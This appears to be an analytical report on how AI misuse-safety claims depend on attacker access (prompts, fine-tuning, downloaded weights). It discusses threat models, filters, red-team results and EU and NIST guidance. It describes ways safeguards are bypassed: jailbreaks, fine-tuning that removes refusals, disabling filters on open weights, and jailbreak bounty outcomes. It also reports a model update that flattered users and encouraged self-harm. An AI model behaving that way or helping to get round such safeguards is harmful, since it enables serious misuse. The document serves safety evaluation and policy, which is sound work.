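# Matching AI safety claims to attacker access: prompts, fine-tuning and full weights

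## Safety claims, threat models and where safeguards sit

AI developers often state that a model is safe against misuse, meaning that it will not give much useful help to people who want to do serious harm. Whether that is true depends on what access those people have to the model. Some can only type questions into a website. Others can pay the provider to train the model further on examples they supply, and others have the model on their own machines and can alter it as they like. A protection that stops someone using the website may be useless against someone with a copy of the model. Computer security researchers have long described the attacker before judging the defense, and AI researchers have adopted this practice.

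### Weights, hosting, fine-tuning and release

A large language model consists mainly of *weights*, or parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. To produce a reply, a program combines those numbers with the user's text, a step called *inference*. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can do this.

Most commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell inference through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text and receive text back. Every request therefore passes through machines the provider controls.

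*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and it changes the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that training on internet-scale data leaves a model with both wanted and unwanted abilities, and that developers then use fine-tuning and human feedback to curb harmful output. An attacker can try to undo the effects of this training by training the model further. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the resulting model.

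An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show that this limits a developer's ability to withdraw a flawed model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

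### What a threat model specifies

A *threat model* describes the attacker a defense should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses for machine-learning systems, treats the threat model as part of the defense itself because it makes the defense's claims falsifiable. Without a stated attacker, either the defense's designers can dismiss any successful attack as one that did not count, or the claim fails immediately because some sufficiently powerful attacker can break any defense.

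The guide lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For misuse of language models, it helps to split "capabilities" into access, skill and budget, because in practice an attacker can have some of these without the others.

The attacker's goal here is what NIST calls misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its output, rather than crashing the service or stealing other users' data. Safety claims usually narrow this to one kind of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Knowledge is what the attacker understands about the model and its defenses. Access is the set of operations the attacker can perform, such as sending prompts, fine-tuning through a provider or changing the weights directly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists knowledge and access separately,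 which is right because neither implies the other. For example, a customer who uploads training data may know the provider's defenses well without seeing the weights, and someone who has downloaded a model may not know how its developer trained it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of a threat model that specifies the attacker's skill and budget. In it, a hypothetical developer defends a hosted assistant against a "novice", a lone person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. The paper defines a misuse attempt as this person spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team to try to evade the safeguards, to learn how hard it is. The argument works only if the red team is on average more competent than the novices it stands in for.

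Whether a safety claim is true can depend on the attacker's budget. In July 2026 the safety organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across harmful questions generally) below an estimated $14,000. Even the better result does not establish what a novice with $25,000 could do.

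Making an attack take longer would not count as protection in every field. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner held that if attacking one defense takes a second and attacking another takes ten, robustness has not increased. They asked whether a successful attack exists at all, while Clymer and colleagues ask whether a person will bother to carry one out. Clymer and colleagues estimate how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt and how much time the safeguards add, then use both to estimate how many attempts still succeed. Both standards are sensible, but a result under the second is weak evidence of safety against more patient attackers.

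### Attackers who know the system

The rule about the attacker's knowledge goes back to at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One of his requirements was that a cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key had to stay secret, since an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the rule as "the enemy knows the system".

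Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to machine learning. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and if attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Commercial filters may not pass this test. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of the controls that act while a model runs, lists classifier weights and thresholds among the details that stay proprietary. A provider can replace these secrets by retraining the filter, but it is less clear that attackers cannot extract them, because anyone with an account can observe which requests get through.

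Researchers developed the terms *white-box* and *black-box* for attacks on classifiers, in which the attacker makes small deliberate changes to an input to cause an error. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate which change will be most effective. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output for each query. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. A defense that survives white-box attacks should also survive black-box attacks, but the reverse does not follow. NIST notes that many past defenses seemed to work against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

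In this literature, a white-box attacker can read the weights but does not change them. Carlini and colleagues exclude attackers who flip bits in the weights or plant a backdoor, because a meaningful defense is possible only if the attacker is restricted. But anyone who downloads a language model's weights can make such changes. NIST puts the power to modify a model's parameters in a separate category, "model control", which covers both public fine-tuning APIs and downloadable weights. So even a thorough white-box test of inputs provides no evidence about what someone could do by retraining the model.

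According to the 2019 guide, an attack outside the stated threat model is useful to know about but does not break the defense. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model therefore does not refute claims about a hosted service. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot use tests of a hosted service as evidence about a copy that anyone can modify.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a customer asks a hosted assistant for a program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands payment. Clymer and colleagues expect leading companies to use the safeguards below.

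An input classifier, a separate model, checks the message first. If it flags the message, the service rejects the request and logs the incident. Suppose the customer has presented the request as coursework and the classifier passes it. The request then reaches the assistant, which the developer has trained to decline such requests (refusal training). An input that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse is a *jailbreak*. If this one works and the assistant writes the program, an output classifier examines the question and answer together and can still block the reply.

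In the last step, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension of the account, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for a banned customer to return. The developer also adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data and, in this example, updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours.

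Only the refusal training is in the weights, which makes it a *model-level safeguard*. The filters, logs, identity checks and bans are *system-level safeguards*, which the provider runs around the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* instead divides safeguards into those that act on people who already have access, those that keep people out, and those that maintain the other two. Its "system safeguards" therefore don't quite match the system-level safeguards defined here.

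Who operates a control also matters. OpenAI gives builders of AI agents a framework for input and output checks, but *Beyond Training* points out that the builder writes the rules. These checks can protect a builder's product from its users, but they don't stop an attacker who is the builder.

Several layers of safeguards are better than one, though it is hard to say by how much. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and missed them independently, one in a thousand would get through. Independence is a strong assumption, since NIST warns that detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same requests and one in ten still gets through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behavior in all contexts, and that evidence of how well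 they work in real use is limited.

### The same model on the attacker's own computer

Now let the same customer download the weights and run the model at home.

| Step | Hosted service | Attacker's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Provider verifies the customer | No account exists |
| Input filter | Provider runs it on every request | Absent, unless the attacker chooses to run one |
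| Refusal training | In the weights | Still in the weights, until the attacker changes them |
| Output filter | Provider runs it on every reply | Absent, unless the attacker chooses to run one |
| Logs, review and bans | Provider sees the requests and can act | The provider sees nothing |
| Later fixes | Provider updates the service | The old copy keeps working |

A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable for honest users, but anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that is part of the weights themselves. Even so, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

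A thief who copies the weights of a closed model also belongs in the right-hand column. The AI Security Institute's principles do not cover protection against theft, so a safeguard evaluation of a hosted model rests on the unstated assumption that the weights will not be stolen.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that even intact safeguards inside the model can do little about misuse, because the model lacks the context. Their main example is phishing, where an ordinary email asks someone to click on a link and the harmful part is the linked page, which is not shown to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They conclude that defenses must sit mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. Cullen O'Keefe, replying in *AI safety is sometimes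 a model property* (2024), accepts much of this but objects to the blanket rule, arguing that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

O'Keefe has the stronger argument on requests that are recognizably dangerous in themselves, but the phishing argument still holds for requests that are not. Another of the essay's examples is out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could still write that what models told would-be bioterrorists was readily available online and that the hard parts lay elsewhere. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. A developer that has reached that judgment can no longer argue that there is nothing to protect.

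### Safeguard claims and capability claims

Developers can argue in two ways that a model will not enable serious misuse. A *capability claim* is that the model could not give seriously harmful help even with its protections removed. A *safeguard claim* is that the model could give such help, but its protections stop attackers from getting it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between two kinds of safety case, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. An inability case relies on tests in which the model does badly at tasks that stand in for the real harm. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer needs a case based on mitigations.

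Capability claims and safeguard claims call for different experiments. To support a capability claim, testers have to remove the protections, because otherwise a refusal will look like an inability. For this, Clymer and colleagues use a version of the assistant trained to answer every request. To support a safeguard claim, testers leave the protections on and try to get past them.

Capability claims are the more robust kind when an attacker has the weights, because stripping the refusals from an incapable model gains the attacker little. But the attacker can also train new abilities into the model, so the claim has to cover what they could plausibly add.

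Developers often make both claims about one model. In the same system card, Anthropic makes a capability claim about a second, higher threshold, judging with some uncertainty that the model cannot replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. For the lower threshold, which the model has crossed, the company relies on safeguards. A safeguard can also depend on a capability claim. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had its next-most-capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some risky topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this switch happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The arrangement protects against misuse only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous work, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it lacks the reasoning capabilities for it.

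Fable also shows why a claim that a model is safe must specify the safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic clearly does not consider the two equally safe to offer to the public, even though they share the same weights.

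A complete safety claim, adapted from an example by Clymer and colleagues, might be that a hosted assistant with its safeguards in place does not raise the expected harm from novices with under $30,000, acting through one specified route, above a threshold T. The evidence for this claim does not support the same claim about a well-funded laboratory or a downloadable model.

A safety claim also needs a date. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored the service worldwide on July 1, with the jailbreak addressed. If the weights had been public, there would have been no service to suspend, and copies already downloaded would have stayed unchanged.

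## Three levels of attacker access and the cases between them

Three *access levels*, defined by what they let an attacker do, cover most situations in which developers make safety claims. With *prompt access*, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs, while the provider, who may not be the developer, runs the model. With *fine-tuning access*, the attacker can also submit training data, and the provider trains and hosts the resulting model. With *weight access*, the attacker has a copy of the parameters and can run or alter the model without the provider.

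| | Prompt access | Fine-tuning access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Inputs | Inputs and training examples | Inputs, training, the weights and all the surrounding software |
| What the provider sees | Every request and reply | Every request and reply, the training data and the customized model | Nothing |
| What the provider can revoke | The account or the whole service | The account, the customized model or the fine-tuning service | Nothing |
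| Model-level safeguards | Intact, though a jailbreak may get past them | The customer's training may weaken or remove them | Present until the attacker removes them |
| System-level safeguards | Filters, monitoring and bans | The same, plus checks on training data | Only those the attacker chooses to run |

Fine-tuning access shares features with both prompt access and full weight access. The customer's examples change the weights, and Casper and colleagues point out that several of the studies showing that models are vulnerable to tampering used fine-tuning APIs. But the provider can still apply filters and bans. It also chooses the training method, can reject examples, and can test the customized model before hosting it. Two companies that offer fine-tuning may therefore be exposed to quite different degrees.

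In its *public safety* analysis, the US telecommunications agency NTIA also treats jailbreaks, fine-tuning through an API and open weights separately. When customers fine-tune through an API, the provider can still moderate the data they send.

Other classifications include attackers who matter less for misuse. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists four kinds of access, two of which match fine-tuning access and weight access. In the other two, the attacker slips malicious samples into somebody else's training data, or publishes a downloadable adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights) that contains a backdoor. Those attacks mostly harm the people who rely on the model, and someone who wants a model's help with a weapon doesn't need them.

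### The claim as a formula

A complete safety claim is about a particular system, meaning a model together with its safeguards and tools. It also needs four quantities. *A* is the set of operations the attacker can perform. *B* is the attacker's budget, counting money, time and skilled labor. *H* is a measure of harm, such as the share of dangerous requests that get a useful answer, and *T* is the threshold it must not reach. The claim is then:

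> For every attacker with operations A and budget B, H < T.

"Our model resists jailbreaks" gives a rough idea of A and leaves out the rest.

Let H(A, B) be the worst case, which is the highest value of H that any attack can reach using only operations in A and costing no more than B. The claim becomes H(A, B) < T. Now consider a weaker attacker, whose operations A′ all belong to A and whose budget B′ is no larger than B. The stronger attacker could carry out every attack that the weaker one could, so the worst case already includes them all. Therefore:

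> H(A′, B′) ≤ H(A, B) < T

A safety claim that holds against one attacker also holds against attackers with less access. It may not hold against an attacker with more access, because the claim doesn't limit what their additional attacks can achieve. Successful attacks remain available to attackers with more access, so if someone with only prompts can push H above T, someone who also has the weights can too.

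Anyone holding the weights can send the model prompts and train it on any examples a fine-tuning customer could upload. So a safety claim that holds against an attacker with the weights should also hold against one with only fine-tuning or prompt access, if the model, tools and budget are the same.

Two models with the same name may not be the same model, because a developer may host a newer version than the one it published. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. In its glossary, "model" can cover versions that are fine-tuned for different purposes or have different tools or safeguards. That broad definition is sensible for a regulator who wants to avoid gaps in coverage, but a result for one version may not hold for another.

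For a test at a higher level of access to cover a lower one, the same budget must also buy an attacker at least as much at the higher level. Running a large model at home takes expensive hardware, while a hosted service charges for the same computation one request at a time. An attacker with $500 might therefore get further with the hosted service than with downloaded weights. A test of what $500 buys with weight access would then not cover attackers who use the hosted service.

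The argument also assumes that H is a worst case for a single attacker. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer instead estimates the expected harm from realistic novices, and this average can fall when people get more access. A novice who would have made progress using the model through a website may choose to download it instead and never get it running. It is reasonable to guess that such a claim also holds at lower levels of access, but this doesn't follow from the definitions.

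Total harm also depends on how many people have access. A company might license its weights to ten firms and sell a hosted service to ten million people. The firms could do less harm in total than the customers, even if each firm is more dangerous than any one customer. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends that they consider whether a planned deployment changes the number of people with access as well as their level of access.

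The rule concerns whether claims are true, and tests give only partial evidence of that. A red team that fails despite having the weights has shown only that the attacks it tried do not work. If it spent all its time retraining the model, it may have missed a prompt that a website customer would find by accident.

### When the hosted product has better tools

Suppose a developer removes the protections from a model, tests it, finds that it cannot give seriously harmful help, and publishes the weights. The developer then sells a hosted agent built on the same weights, with web search, a place to run code and some specialist scientific software. A customer has only prompt access, but can have the agent run the specialist software, which the testers of the bare weights never did. The test with full weight access therefore does not show that the agent is safe against attackers with only prompt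 access.

A recital in the EU text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, commits developers to considering the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, because these can change how well safeguards work. An appendix to the Code of Practice also requires developers to test with tools equivalent to those they expect the model to have in use. The inference holds again if the testers gave the bare model tools at least as good as the hosted product's, but it will fail at the next upgrade unless the developer repeats the test.

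Attackers who hold a model's weights can also give it tools, so a test that assumes this access should include the best tools they could plausibly get. These include other models. Someone who pairs a closed model with an open one may be able to do things that tests of either model alone would miss.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a model that is capable in chemistry and wants to know what safety claims it can make at each level of attacker access. It runs two tests, each with a $50,000 budget and the same web search and code tools at every level.

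The first is a refusal test. Testers send 500 dangerous requests, and H is the share that get a useful answer. The developer has set T at 5%. The second is a capability test of 150 problems that stand in for the hard steps of making a weapon. H is the share the model solves, and T is 30%, because the developer's experts believe a model below that level would not enable a novice to complete the whole process.

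| Level | Dangerous requests answered (T = 5%) | Hard problems solved (T = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt access | 11 of 500 (2.2%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Fine-tuning access | 430 of 500 (86%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| Weight access | 490 of 500 (98%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |

The model passes the refusal test when testers can only prompt it, which supports a claim that its safeguards hold against attackers who have only prompts and up to $50,000. It fails badly after fine-tuning, and it also fails when testers have the full weights, where they get almost every request answered. So the developer cannot claim that the safeguards hold against anyone who can train the model.

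The model's capability score of 4% at prompt access is poor evidence of inability, because the model refused most of the problems. After fine-tuning removed the refusals, it answered nearly all of them and its score rose to 16%. With access to the weights, the testers also trained the model on extra chemistry, and it reached 22%. That is still below the 30% threshold, so the developer can make a capability claim at weight access, which also covers customers who can only fine-tune or send prompts.

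With only 150 problems, a 95% confidence interval around 22% reaches about 29%, so the claim barely clears the threshold. The interval reflects only chance in which problems went into the test and doesn't account for attackers who train the model better than the testers did. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety because people keep learning how to misuse and augment a model after its release. A cautious developer would want a wider margin before publishing a model it can't take back.

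Suppose the developer then launches a hosted agent with specialist chemistry software, and a version of the agent without refusals solves 51 of the 150 problems (34%). The capability claim is false for the hosted product, even though its customers have only prompt access. The developer has to rely on safeguards for that product and must rerun the refusal test with the software connected. If anyone can buy the software, the capability claim is also false for attackers who have the weights.

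### Cases that do not fit neatly

Some APIs return token probabilities as well as text. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Two refusals can read the same even though the model came close to complying in only one case, and the probabilities can reveal the difference. The customer still cannot change the model, and the provider still sees every request, so this is prompt access with one extra operation in A. A claim tested with probabilities visible also covers customers who see only text, but testing on text alone does not support a claim about customers who see the probabilities.

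The Code of Practice lists raw outputs of this kind among the things evaluators may need, along with a model's internal activations and its gradients, which indicate how changes to the weights or the input would alter the output. It warns that such access can put the model's security at risk. One worry is *extraction*, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to reconstruct part of it. If extraction succeeded on a large enough scale, prompt access would become closer to weight access.

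Open weights hosted by a third party look like prompt access from the customer's side. The host can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, and NIST recommends that platforms offering models for direct use add safeguards of this kind. But a customer blocked by the filters can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, so the developer's safety claim has to hold against attackers with full weights, however careful the host is. The host can make a narrower claim about its own service, for example that it gives no dangerous help to novices who lack the hardware or skill to run the model elsewhere. This claim has some value because many people will not bother to switch.

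Prompt access is the right level for a closed model on a cloud company's servers, because the customer can't download the model. The developer relies on the cloud company to monitor and ban users, so a claim about those safeguards has to cover both companies.

Vetted customers are harder to assign to an access level. Suppose a provider lets approved laboratories use a version of its assistant with weaker biology filters. These customers send prompts like everyone else, so A is the same, but the system is different, and a claim about the public version gives little information about the laboratories' version. If the worst case stays below T with the weaker filters, it should also stay below T with stronger ones. Vetting changes who can be an attacker, so a claim that relies on it has to include the chance that an attacker lies to get approved, steals an approved account or already works at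 an approved laboratory.

Independent evaluators are a special case of vetted customers. The Code of Practice asks developers to give them the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, through an API, on the developer's premises or in other ways. An evaluator's login may therefore be more useful to an attacker than any jailbreak of the public product.

An attacker who steals a model's weights has weight access. NIST distinguishes *unauthorized access*, such as breaking in to take the weights, from *unauthorized use*, such as jailbreaking a service the attacker is allowed to use. A refusal test provides evidence only about unauthorized use. To cover both, a developer has to multiply the harm from weight access by the probability of theft and add the result to its estimate of harm from the hosted service.

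### One ladder or several axes

Each of the three access levels includes the operations of the one below it, but an attacker with more access is not necessarily more dangerous. A professional chemist using a website may be more or less dangerous than a novice who has downloaded the model. In the formula, the novice has the larger A and the chemist has the larger B. A claim about one attacker carries over to another only if the other's A and B are both no larger, so a claim about either of these two does not carry over to the other.

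So budget needs its own axis, and skill probably needs to be separate from money, because someone planning a mass-casualty attack can't easily advertise for skilled help even if they can pay for it. The Code of Practice gives a specific description of the outside attackers who might attempt theft. They have the abilities of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months, up to €1 million, and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no foothold in the company. The Code doesn't define people who misuse a model they can already reach in comparable detail. Developers need only match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors "relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and they write the scenarios themselves.

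Testers sometimes make up for a limit on one axis by giving the red team more on another. NIST recommends comparing a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the real attacker, and making up for any shortfall in other ways, such as giving the team more access to the model. For example, a team with two weeks might get a version without filters, to stand in for an attacker with a year. This is a practical way to test against patient attackers, but nobody knows how much access makes up for how much time, so any conclusion about the patient attacker is a judgment that the carry-down rule does not support.

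Identity checks do not need their own axis because they do not change what an attacker can do after getting in. They reduce how many people get in and make it harder to return after a ban. The checks belong with the system's safeguards, and the resources an attacker uses to get past them are deducted from B.

Adding more levels would not solve these problems. SIIA (2024), a trade association, urged US officials to assess risk along a "level-of-access gradient" that runs from fully closed models through hosted access, API access, API fine-tuning and access to weights, to training data and code. The first few steps are useful, but reading the training data doesn't let anyone do anything to a model, so it is better to count it as knowledge. A person can have either the data or the weights without the other, and neither position ranks higher.

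NIST's newest taxonomy of attacks, the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), also uses several categories: the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, the type of system, and the stage of its life cycle. The draft focuses on attacks against AI agents, and NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until December 18.

### What the EU and NIST texts require

Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Developers must judge this "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The two example attacks require different levels of access. A company that published its weights after testing only against jailbreaks would have trouble showing that it had complied. However, the measure does not define access levels or set a numerical threshold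 for "sufficiently robust".

Other parts of the text distinguish between issues that the phrase "safe model" combines. An appendix on sources of risk has separate entries for tool access, release and distribution strategies, "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", and theft. The example mitigations include limiting API access to vetted users and withholding the weights at first. Developers must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

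Before putting a model on the market, developers send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. They must justify their view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a hosted model, one obvious condition is publication of the weights. Developers must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which is close to requiring both a safeguard claim and a capability claim. A developer could meet these requirements without stating A and B in one sentence, but a reader at the AI Office should be able to work out most of A.

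NIST's draft guide is more direct about access. It recommends that red teams consider every level an attacker might have, from limited API access to direct access to the code and parameters, and find "the minimum level of access (if any)" at which they succeed. Under the carry-down rule, if the lowest level at which a team succeeds is fine-tuning access, the safeguard claim fails there and at weight access, and the developer might still make it only for prompt access. The team should also have at least as much information as an attacker would. NIST also recommends that developers record the level of access used in each red-team exercise and the level each deployment provides, so that readers can check whether the two match.

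The guide treats fine-tuning through an API as a separate decision, warning that customers may train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. It also suggests offering a model through an API before publishing the weights. The models it covers include those that someone "could easily" modify to become dangerous, whatever safeguards they ship with, so a good refusal score does not exempt a model.

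NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has the clearest official wording on access levels, but it is voluntary, and many of its recommendations begin with "consider". It is a second draft, which was open for comment until March 15, 2025. NIST has since issued later documents in the same series, including one on the statistics of model evaluations, but the misuse guide appears to remain a draft. The EU text has more force because companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with a law.

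## Claims about attackers who can only send prompts

A developer can make its strongest safeguard claims about a hosted model whose customers can only send prompts, because the provider runs every layer of protection and can update each one after an attack. Even in this setting, nobody has shown that a leading model's safeguards stop every skilled and patient attacker. Tests can instead measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards, which depends heavily on who is attacking and what counts as success.

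### What each layer adds

Refusal training stops many people who ask directly, but it does much less against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with only its built-in safety training, and 4.4% succeeded after the company added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. Anthropic calls them *constitutional classifiers* because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version used 23.7% more compute and made the service refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

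That version judged questions and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement. A *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute, scores every exchange while the model is writing. The system sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. It then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. In a month-long trial, the system ran in the background on real traffic and flagged 0.05% of queries.

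The probe and the larger classifier agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

Monitoring across conversations and account bans act on users instead of single requests. They support a safety claim mainly by making repeated attempts harder. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the provider closes an account after five suspicious attempts, an attacker would need about 200 accounts on average. A bounty that invites people to keep attacking doesn't test these defenses, so its results may understate how hard the real service is to break.

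Providers also try to find jailbreaks that are already circulating. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Fixing a jailbreak quickly reduces the number of people who can copy the first misuse, though it doesn't prevent that misuse.

### What a prompt-level claim must specify

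The formula in the previous section leaves room for the attacker's operations, budget, harm and threshold. At prompt access, filling it in means stating:

- whether the attacker gets one attempt or many
- whether an attempt is one message or a long conversation
- how skilled the attacker is
- how many hours, queries and accounts the attacker can use
- which kind of harm the claim covers
- whether one jailbreak has to work across many requests
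- what counts as a harmful answer
- which version of the safeguards was running

Changing any of these, such as the number of attempts, can greatly change the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% success rate per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will do better than this, and one who repeats an approach that can't work will do worse.

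The attack method also matters, and longer conversations are not always more effective. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested several attacks on seven models, using 50 hard biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, 18.7% under the best single-message jailbreak, and 13.0% under a multi-turn jailbreak. The best single-message method beat the multi-turn one on six of the seven models, so a developer that tested only multi-turn attacks would have missed the most effective attack on those six.

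The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on the type of harm requested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the testing team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gap to developers' deliberate investment in defending against a narrow set of requests. A safety claim based on the five-hour figure would greatly overstate the model's resistance to other harmful requests.

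Even "cybersecurity" is too broad a description of the harm. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. Their targets include ransomware and exploit development, but fraud and social engineering without malware are left to other safeguards. The classifiers also aim to block the discovery of software flaws only where other widely available models couldn't easily find them, so what they block here should change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

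Whether a jailbreak counts as a failure depends on how broadly it works. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying than narrow ones because making a weapon takes many steps. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its classifiers in a challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a method the organizers called borderline-universal, and two combined several separate jailbreaks. The system failed four times if passing every level counts as a failure, but only once if the jailbreak must also be universal. An attacker who needs eight answers may be served as well by several narrow jailbreaks as by a universal one.

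Definitions of a universal jailbreak also vary. In an earlier bounty with 183 active participants, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a field, but their main result is about jailbreaks that got answers to all eight of their questions.

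An answer that counts as a successful jailbreak may still fail in a laboratory, because grading methods can miss technical errors. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, which looks for technical keywords, by putting deliberate errors into chemistry answers. The keyword method lowered the score for only 10.5% of them. Their own method, which compares each stage of an answer with reference answers, caught 50.9%.

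Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The size of the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less, so it would be unwise to count this loss as a safeguard.

Finally, the safeguards change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut the number of biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The company aimed to stop interrupting harmless questions, and it may well have done so without letting more dangerous ones through, but a test from June can't establish that.

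### How Anthropic's classifiers performed

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the classifiers by paying outsiders to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
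|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Probe and larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

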